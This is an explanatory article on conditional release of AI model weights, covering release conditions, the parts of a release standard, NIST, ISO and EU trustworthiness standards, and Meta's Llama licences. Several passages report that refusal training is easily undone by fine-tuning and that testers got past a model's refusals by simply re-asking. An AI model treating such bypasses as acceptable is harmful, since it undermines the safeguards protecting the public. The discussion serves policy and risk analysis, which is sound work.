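# Conditional release of AI model weights and the standards that define trustworthiness

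## Model weights, kinds of release condition, and what a standard must contain

Conditional release means sharing an AI model's weights only when a requirement is met. For example, the developer may first have to show that the model passes certain tests, or may share it only with people it has vetted. The practice exists because once weights are published, the developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw the copies. Companies and governments have written such requirements into licences, safety policies, technical standards and laws, but they disagree about how safe a model has to be and who gets to judge.

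Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model answers a prompt through a very long calculation in which it multiplies its inputs by these numbers. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them over an enormous number of examples until the answers improve. The values determine how the model behaves, according to a 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. The larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI published in 2025 has 117 billion weights, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and strong enough hardware can run the model without contacting the company that made it. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training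 a model from scratch.

### From hosted service to public download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open source" is a stronger claim, since it normally covers the training data and training code as well. Most models called open source do not qualify, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Outsiders can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them. Formal definitions of open-source AI also consider the licence, which matters in law. For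 misuse, the weights are what matter, because a person needs them to repurpose the model.

Developers can provide access to a model in several ways without publishing its weights. In a hosted service, the model stays on the developer's machines, and users reach it through a chat page or an API, a connection for other software. The developer can then apply service-level safeguards: filtering requests, looking for patterns of abuse, closing accounts, and changing the model or switching it off. Some companies also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a private variant and runs it on its own servers. The company can still shut the variant down but has less control over its behaviour. NTIA cites research in which outsiders used hosted fine-tuning to remove protections from OpenAI's GPT-4.

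The next condition is gated download, in which only approved applicants, such as vetted researchers, receive a copy of the weights. The last is public download. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis at Tsinghua University, treats public release of the weights as the critical line because the developer's operational control ends there. In one respect, the developer loses control earlier, under gated download, because it cannot reach the copies that approved recipients hold, and only a contract and good faith keep those copies from spreading.

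### What release costs and what it brings

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can reverse the release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open weights have "no undo button". Deleting the file from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

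A developer that releases a model's weights no longer sees prompts, so it cannot spot abuse, trace an incident to a user or ban an account. Filters run in separate software around the model, so they do not come with the weights. Updates are also much less effective, because the developer cannot fix a flaw for everyone at once, as the host of a closed model can. Users have to choose to install the corrected version, which attackers will not do.

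The protections that travel with the file are those the developer trained into the model, chiefly its refusal of harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone who holds the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Researchers are working on sturdier protections, with mixed results so far. Tse and colleagues also note that a professional team can remove a safeguard and republish the altered model, which people with no special skill can then download.

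Closed, hosted models can be unsafe too, because users trick them into giving forbidden answers. Some control over the largest open models is possible because they need data-centre hardware, so most people who run them depend on a commercial host, which can receive takedown requests. NTIA still judges that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

Many users want open weights because of this loss of control. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone. A business can build on the model knowing that no supplier will change or retire it. AISI lists this benefit alongside private hosting and adaptation to special tasks. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, and so do auditors who want to test a developer's claims for themselves. Communities can adapt a model to languages that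 large companies neglect. Security teams responding to an attack can inspect a model and run it on their own systems. Tse and colleagues add the political argument that open weights spread the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few rich firms and countries.

Price also matters, and lower prices help attackers as well as legitimate users. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack would cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

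Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes an American ban on open-weight models for strategic reasons. He accepts that users can often remove the guardrails and that no developer can recall a downloaded model, but argues that most of the capable open models are Chinese and would go on spreading without American competition. He would rather have the US government pay for safer open models.

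Quantitative data on the benefits and harms of open-weight models is scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what these models contribute to the economy, so they relied on older work on open-source software. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The warning is fair, though it leaves developers with little evidence except tests of the model itself.

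### Four kinds of condition

Release conditions differ in what must be true before a developer releases the weights. Some concern the model itself. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, for example, it examined how the model performed on dangerous biology and how well its safeguards resisted tampering. The advantage of such a condition is that every copy of the model keeps the property it secures, provided that property survives fine-tuning.

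Other conditions limit who can receive the weights. For example, a developer might send them only to researchers it has checked. This works as long as every recipient keeps the file private. Conditions on use are set out in a licence, which might allow the downloader to do anything except build weapons. The difficulty is that the developer cannot see how the weights are used after release. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's Llama models although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

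A condition can also concern outside defences rather than the model or its users. For example, a developer might hold back a model with strong biology skills until companies that make DNA to order are required to check each order for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues include this idea in their framework as societal resilience. They weigh three sources of exposure (where people will run the model, who might abuse it, and what it can do) against the harm a society can absorb, so a model that is too risky to publish this year could become acceptable later without any change to the model.

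Software security shows why the timing of a release matters. According to *Open-weight models*, a running record kept by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes but before they had delivered them to users. A release condition on outside defences could require software makers to close this gap before the weights are released.

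### The five parts of a release standard

Whoever decides whether a release condition has been met needs a standard to judge it by. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no standard in common use, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A year later Tse and colleagues observed that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models still did not exist.

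A usable standard has five parts: a property the model must have, a way to measure it, a threshold that separates a pass from a fail, someone to check the result, and a consequence of failure. An invented case shows what each one does. Suppose that a company called Alder has trained a model with a gift for biology and has promised to release the weights "only if the model is trustworthy". A full standard behind that promise could look like this:

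- Property: the model gives people without laboratory training no substantial new help in making a dangerous virus.
- Measurement: specialists spend four weeks fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals and sharpen its biology, then put 200 laboratory questions to it.
- Threshold: it may score at most 3 percentage points above the best model that anyone can already download, which scores 50 percent.
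- Checker: an outside institute repeats the test and publishes the result.
- Consequence: if the model fails, Alder keeps it on its own servers for at least six months and may retest only after retraining it.

If the standard doesn't name the property a model must have, Alder's engineers can take "trustworthy" to mean reliable. The model then passes because it seldom crashes or invents facts, even though nobody has asked it about viruses.

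Suppose two teams agree on which property to test but not on how to measure it. The first tests the model as it would ship, and it refuses nearly everything and scores 4 percent. The second removes the refusals first, and the model scores 58 percent. Both figures are correct, but they would support opposite decisions. The second score also depends on who is attacking, since a beginner with a weekend will extract less than a funded team with six months. Zhang therefore wants evaluators to specify the assumed attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they begin. He also quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that present tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe. On that view, a pass means only that one kind of attacker, with one budget, did not succeed.

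Alder's model scores 58, and the best existing one scores 50. Without a threshold, the people deciding whether eight points is too many would have spent a year building the model and already seen the result. Fixing a number in advance spares them the temptation to choose one that lets the model pass, but the number can still be badly chosen. Alder's threshold measures marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. NTIA favours that comparison but cautions that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to publish another. Tse and colleagues also warn that small steps add up. If five releases in a row each score 3 points above the last, every one of them passes and the public ends up with a model 15 points stronger.

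Without an outside checker, Alder can end its fine-tuning after one afternoon and truthfully report a low score. Outsiders can run the test properly only once the weights are released, which is too late for a bad result to prevent the release.

Alder needs to specify the consequence even though its promise already rules out release, because the promise does not stop it from retraining the model for a weekend and repeating the test until a lucky run scores 53. Nor does it stop Alder from giving the file to forty "partners". Zhang describes the safety policies of the large developers as sets of if-then commitments, which tie a measured capability to a safeguard that the company has named beforehand. Past one threshold, the company may admit only verified users, and past a higher one it may not release the model publicly. He adds that it is unclear whether companies would keep these commitments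 under commercial pressure.

### Early cases and the present gap

Developers were trying out release conditions well before anyone wrote standards for them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only a version less than a tenth of that size because it worried about fake news, spam and impersonation. Larger versions followed in May and August and the full model in November, by which time OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Meta instead restricted who could receive its weights. In February 2023 it offered the first LLaMA weights to researchers who applied, deciding case by case. Within about two weeks the files were circulating on the open internet, a leak that NTIA later cited in discussing how adversaries can alter models and pass them on. Meta's approach relied on every approved recipient keeping the weights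 private, a risk OpenAI had avoided by keeping each larger model to itself until it was ready to release it.

The importance of such decisions today depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full ability, so it probably underrated them slightly.

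In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate: 160 for GLM-5.3, the leading open model, against 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The October estimate does not show that the gap had widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests and models. In May, Epoch AI had reported an average lag of four months in general ability.

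In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published in December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) made his own estimates by matching each leading open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a general index. As of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The lag depends on the end date used. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Moonshot had been selling hosted access since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and counting to that date would give a lag of 52 days.

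The choice of test may matter more. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. One plausible reason is that public questions end up in training data. Estimates that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap. All of these estimates also leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

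AISI regards the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the safeguards. A few months is not long for a hospital or a water company, and it is a tight limit for any release condition that depends on outside defences being ready. Thresholds like Alder's are also unstable because the leading open model changes quickly. It was GLM-5.2 in the July estimate, GLM-5.3 in October and Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, so a company that tests its own model against the best open one may find the comparison out of date by launch.

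## Trustworthiness in the NIST, ISO and European standards

Alder's promise to release its model "only if the model is trustworthy" meant little because the company had not defined the word. Standards bodies have defined it several times, but mainly for organisations that build or use a finished AI system. Deciding whether to publish weights is a different problem, and these definitions help developers with only part of it.

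### The NIST list

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- Valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application", and it performs "as required, without failure, for a given time interval". Accuracy and robustness belong here.
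- Safe: the system does not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: a secure system keeps its "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by shutting out unauthorised users. A resilient one withstands unexpected events, or degrades safely when it cannot.
- Accountable and transparent: transparency is the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs. NIST does not define accountability separately but holds that it presupposes transparency.
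- Explainable and interpretable: explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means, given the purpose of the system.
- Privacy-enhanced: the system respects norms and practices that "help to safeguard human autonomy, identity, and dignity".
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible deal with harmful bias and discrimination, whether the source is an institution, the data and computation, or human thinking.

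NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics. It leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to human judgment. A developer who adopts NIST's list therefore has a set of properties but lacks the other four parts of a release standard.

### An open-weight model against the list

Suppose Alder tests its biology model against the seven characteristics before publishing the weights. Some tests require only the weights file. Alder can measure accuracy on a fixed set of laboratory questions, then reword them to see whether the model still answers correctly. It can check whether the model recites personal details from its training data, and compare the scores the model gives to job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It can also fine-tune the model for four weeks to find out how long the refusals last. The results apply to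 every unaltered copy.

But they are narrower than the characteristics themselves. NIST ties validity to an intended use, and a file of weights has no single use. One person may download it to summarise patient notes and another to mark homework. NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, so a hospital would have to repeat the accuracy tests on its own notes. Fairness also varies with the application. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups but which people with disabilities still cannot use. The fault would often lie in the interface, which Alder does not build.

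Safety depends even more on deployment, because each user sets the "defined conditions" after release. NIST's recommended practical measures include real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down or modify it. Alder gives these up when it publishes the weights. A hospital can provide them for its own installation but not for copies run by others. Privacy could improve if the hospital keeps patient data on its own machines, although that depends on who can read the records there. If someone fine-tunes the model and it then recommends a fatal dose, testing the original weights will not establish who is accountable.

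Of the characteristics NIST lists, security fits an open release worst. NIST counts model theft among the common security concerns, but theft is not a concern for a model that Alder gives away. A downloader can still confirm that a file matches the one Alder published and run it on a well-defended server. The most important danger in a release decision is that someone will use the model to hurt other people, yet NIST's chapter mentions misuse only in a parenthesis about resilience. Alder could place its virus question under safety, since help with making a virus endangers life, but the list doesn't require Alder to ask that question or to remove the model's refusals first.

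Some of the characteristics also conflict. If Alder filtered certain virology papers out of the training data and wanted outsiders to be able to confirm it, it could publish the list of papers. Auditors could then check the work, but an attacker would learn which papers to retrain the model on to restore the knowledge. Özcan and colleagues argue more generally that publishing training data and code alongside the weights helps scientists reproduce a model but can also make it easier to retrain for harm. If the training data includes medical records, transparency also conflicts with privacy.

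NIST gives further examples of conflicts between characteristics. Developers may have to trade accuracy for interpretability, and privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which affects fairness. NIST notes that measuring such a conflict does not show how to resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This is a problem for Alder, which may be able to strengthen one characteristic only by weakening another.

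### The ISO definition and the 42001 certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. The committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The definition comes from a 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028. According to the notes to the definition, the relevant characteristics vary with the context and the product, and examples include reliability, security, privacy, safety and transparency.

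The word "verifiable" is useful because it rules out trust based only on reputation. The phrase "stakeholder expectations" is harder to apply to a public release. A vaccine laboratory may expect Alder's model to answer every question about viruses, while the public expects it to refuse some. Both are stakeholders, and the definition gives no way to choose between their expectations.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) concerns how an organisation manages AI. To comply, a company sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits its own work and corrects faults. An outside auditor can then certify the management system, but not the safety or accuracy of any particular model. Alder could hold a certificate and still publish a model that fails its virus test, provided it had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons for accepting it.

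The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system. It ruled the standard unsuitable, citing basic differences between the standard and the Act in their aims and their understanding of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to a company's own goals, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company might manage the first kind of risk well, for instance by insuring itself against lawsuits, without making anyone else safer.

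### Europe's trustworthiness framework

EU product laws usually state general requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law, unless they can prove otherwise. The standards for AI are drafted by JTC 21, a joint committee that the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021.

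One of the committee's projects is the AI trustworthiness framework, prEN 18229, where "pr" marks a draft. Its writers are experts in the working group on foundational and societal aspects, who join through their national standards bodies. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, still describes the original plan, which was to set general trustworthiness requirements for any sector and a method for adapting them to particular uses. The committee later divided the project into two parts, one of them on accuracy and robustness, as an earlier sheet from Portail Qualité shows. By July 2026 there were three parts, covering logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN's catalogue still titles the second part "Accuracy and robustness", although the description below the title is about transparency.

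Under the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026 draft), a provider must design an AI system to record events automatically throughout its life, such as changes in its accuracy or security status. If the system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. The logs are meant to let an authority check later whether the system was operating as the version that went on sale. Logging, like the filters on a hosted service, runs in software separate from the weights, so it does not come with them.

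None of the three parts was finished in late 2026. The logging draft went out for public comment in May, and publication was planned for 30 May 2027. According to DIN, German experts and the public could comment on the human oversight draft until 7 October. DIN expected to issue the transparency draft in January 2027. The wider programme is also behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the harmonised standards, EN 18286 on quality management. The delay helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

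Part of the reason is the size of the job. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points to limited resources, the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no international standard had covered. JTC 21 could have shared some of the work with ISO and IEC, but it declined to develop the risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly because of the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

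In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. It allowed publication without a final vote if the public enquiry went well, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). The law firm CMS reported complaints that these measures weakened the principle of consensus. Publication was then due by the end of 2026, but the logging standard will be at least five months late.

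People outside the committee have also objected to its secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a membership questionnaire, but admitted that it holds no official figures. The committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

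Even when complete, these standards will not govern the release of a general-purpose model like Alder's. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses or regulated products, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the current work focuses on them. The Act also allows for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers of those models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which does not bring the same presumption of compliance. The standards affect Alder only indirectly, when someone builds its model into a high-risk system such as a tool for screening job applicants.

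### Product, process and release

A product standard applies to a finished system with a purpose. The Commission reviews harmonised standards against a checklist that calls for requirements on the product's design and properties, with reproducible tests and no room for arbitrary choices. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool built on Alder's weights that meets every such requirement. It keeps logs, nurses can overrule it, and it is accurate for that hospital's patients. This is good evidence about the tool, but no evidence about what a stranger could do with the same weights after removing the model's refusals. Conversely, a model too inaccurate for any hospital might be harmless to publish.

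ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are process standards, which concern how an organisation works. Two companies can follow equally careful procedures and reach opposite decisions. Alder's model beat the best open one by 8 points, so a company that limits this lead to 3 points would withhold the model, while one with a limit of 10 would publish it, and both could keep their certificates. An auditor could usefully check that a company had set a limit in advance and obeyed it, but the limit would have to come from outside these standards.

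Released weights cannot be recalled, so a release decision has to account for everyone who might obtain them and anything those people might do to the weights. A certified process and a compliant product do not settle that decision, even together, because neither sets a limit on how much dangerous help a model may give.

A survey by Özcan and colleagues, dated July 2025 and posted in February 2026, found no common set of AI rules across the EU, the United States, China, Britain and international forums. American guidance was voluntary, Chinese rules dealt more with content and user rights than with dangerous capabilities, and the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had produced no shared approach.

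Company practice was just as uneven. Meta had a safety framework but released Llama 4 without publishing an assessment against it. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek released a downloadable model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is only suggestive, as Özcan and colleagues concede, because general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk.

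One proposal is to base access to a model on how safe the model has been shown to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crosses a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer could offer the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Another option is a sandbox, a controlled environment where researchers can experiment with a model without getting the weights. Under the proposal, the developer should not release the model at all if no form of release is safe enough.

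These tiers attach consequences to a standard, which neither NIST nor ISO does, but the thresholds between them are still missing. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds using safety cases, which are structured arguments that link a precise claim about a model to the evidence for it. The restricted download is the weakest tier, given how quickly Meta's first LLaMA weights leaked from approved researchers. A sandbox avoids that problem but shuts out anyone who needs to work on the weights directly.

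### Whether the word should stay broad

One can reasonably argue for keeping "trustworthy" as broad as NIST and ISO have made it. A bank deciding on loans and a laboratory designing proteins face different dangers, and a single set of thresholds would suit neither. NIST observes that the characteristics of trustworthiness rarely all apply in one setting and that developers and users may see the same system differently. A broad vocabulary at least lets them discuss the same list of concerns. It also stays useful longer than a test score, which new models can make irrelevant within months.

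The objection to NIST's advice is that nobody can enforce it. If a regulator accused Alder of publishing an untrustworthy model, Alder could reply that it had weighed safety against transparency and scientific benefit in its own context, as NIST advises. The regulator would have no numerical threshold to cite. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, argues that without a shared standard the public has to take developers' word that a release is safe.

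For release decisions, the objection is the stronger argument, because a mistake is permanent and most of the people at risk have no say in the choice. The definition of trustworthiness need not be narrowed for every purpose. A government or company could keep the NIST list as a guide and make release depend on one measurable property, such as how much a model helps a novice make a virus after fine-tuning. The choice of property matters, as prEN 18229 shows. The standard moved from general requirements to specific ones that an inspector can check, yet a developer could satisfy its logging rules without learning whether the model's weights are safe to publish.

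A formal standard may also take too long to develop. Özcan and colleagues would ideally like an ISO certification for open release, but they expect the process to lag behind the technology, so they turn to the safety institutes first. The logging part of prEN 18229 took just over two years to go from project start to public enquiry.

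## Conditions written into licences: Meta's Llama

A developer can attach conditions to a release without waiting for a standards body. It can write them into the licence, the legal text that gives downloaders permission to use the weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models is the best-known example. Most of its terms concern what people do with a model after downloading it, so to enforce them Meta has to discover a violation and then persuade or compel the violator to stop.

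### The Llama 4 terms

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model free of charge if they keep to its terms. They accept those terms by clicking a button or by using any part of the material.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which forms part of the licence, lists the prohibited uses. Most involve breaking the law, risking death or injury, or deceiving people. They include terrorism, malware, spam, fake reviews and practising medicine without authorisation. Meta also bans military use, espionage and the operation of critical infrastructure. Users may not deliberately remove safety measures, so someone who fine-tunes Llama to remove its refusals breaks the policy even if the altered model never harms anyone.

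Some of these bans are hard to interpret. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for unrelated work. Meta defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that is meant to mislead or does so, a definition that seems to cover honest mistakes. Anyone with a prohibited or doubtful use can write to Meta, which considers requests case by case. In effect, Meta wrote the standard, judges whether people have met it and can grant exceptions.

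The most exact threshold in the licence concerns a company's number of users, not safety. If a company's products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before Llama 4 came out, the company has no rights to the model unless Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse for any reason. Only that month counts, so a start-up that grows past 700 million later keeps its licence. When the same clause appeared in the Llama 2 terms, Fortune (2023) described it as a way to lock out rivals.

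The Llama 4 licence also grants no rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta published accept images, so the exclusion covers the whole release. Europeans may still use products that others build with the models. An engineer who lives in Paris and works for an American company may use Llama 4 at work but not for a hobby. The exclusion therefore does little to keep the models out of Europe, and it applies regardless of how dangerous the use is.

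People who modify Llama own their modifications. If they distribute the result, they must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta explains that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be enough. Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin the new model's name with "Llama". Meta banned such training under the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences but has allowed it since Llama 3.1.

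If a user breaks any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the weights and stop using them. A user who sues Meta for infringing their intellectual property through Llama automatically loses the licence. California law governs the agreement, and California courts have exclusive jurisdiction.

### Meta's licences in 2026

Meta now uses different terms for small and large models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence that allows use for any purpose. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay the same day in favour of American open models, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

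The restrictions returned in October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion weights, under a new Muse Model License. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) describes the main terms. Developers can adapt the model or build it into their own software for free, but products must carry a label naming it. Meta still prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.

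The new commercial threshold applies to companies that Meta can easily find because they advertise the model to customers. Meta also attached a condition to the model itself. According to *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the thresholds in the company's internal framework. Outsiders could download the weights before they could read the full evaluation report, which was not ready on launch day.

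### Contract, copyright and remedies

If a weapons manufacturer built Llama 4 into a targeting system, Meta would have to find out before it could enforce the licence. Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies, so it depends on tips, published research and the manufacturer's own advertising. It provides an email address for reporting violations. The "Built with Llama" label would help, but a company that breaks the rules has an incentive to leave it off.

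Meta would then need a legal claim. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta could easily show agreement if the manufacturer clicked the button, while someone who got the file from a friend may never have seen the terms. Meta's wording treats use as acceptance, but American courts generally want evidence that the user had fair notice.

Copyright would also apply to people who never agreed to the licence, because anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes it. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case about a computer-generated picture, but an algorithm sets the value of each weight during training. A developer could answer that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method, but a court might regard those as choices about a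 process rather than creative expression. Meta's lawyers allowed for this doubt by licensing the company's "intellectual property or other rights" in Llama.

Even if copyright protects the weights, it may not cover every term of the licence. In a 2010 dispute over software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A ban on generating spam could therefore be an ordinary contractual promise. Meta would then have to show what it had lost from the breach, which is difficult when the victims are other people.

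If Meta won, a court could order the manufacturer to pay damages, stop using Llama and delete its copies. The order would not retrieve copies the manufacturer had already passed on.

### Download gates and takedowns

Meta requires applicants to fill in a form with their details and accept the terms before they can download Llama from its Hugging Face page. This gives Meta a record it could use in a later contract claim. The form does much less to control who gets the weights, because the licence allows recipients to redistribute them and other Hugging Face accounts have posted copies that require no application.

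A hosting site can remove files faster than a court can act. In March 2023, after the first LLaMA weights leaked, GitHub took down a script for downloading them when Meta sent a copyright notice. Under American law, a site that responds promptly to such notices avoids liability for its users' infringement, so it has good reason to comply without asking whether copyright protects weights. If the user objects, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court, where Meta could have to argue that question. The procedure covers only copyright, so a complaint that someone has used Llama for fraud would not qualify.

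Hosting sites can also act under their own rules. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from an abusive message board.

Companies that run large models for customers are easier to influence. Muse Spark Open was available through seven such services at launch, and Meta could cut off any that broke its terms. But Meta advertised in the same announcement that two Apple desktop computers can hold the entire model, so a user who loses access to a host could buy the machines and continue in private.

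### The Chinese military case

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Some of the researchers worked for the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Their June 2024 paper described a system for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues. Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was.

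Meta replied that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and contrary to its acceptable use policy. That policy bans military use, but it may not have applied, because Meta introduced it with Llama 2 in July 2023. If ChatBIT used the original LLaMA, as the description suggests, it fell under the older licence, which allowed only non-commercial research. The researchers could also have obtained the leaked file without agreeing to any licence.

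Meta could have declared any licence terminated and demanded that the researchers delete the weights. It could also have sued in California, though a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American judgment against Chinese army scientists. Meta responded publicly with the statement and argued that a single outdated model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. Three days after the report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors, as an exception to the same ban.

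### Responsible and permissive licences

Other developers have tried to standardise restrictions on use. Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people use and modify a model but forbid certain harmful purposes. The "open" versions, called OpenRAIL, let anyone redistribute the model, commercially or otherwise, as long as they pass the same prohibitions on to the next user. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under an OpenRAIL licence in 2022. Unlike Meta's licence, OpenRAIL has no clause aimed at large competitors.

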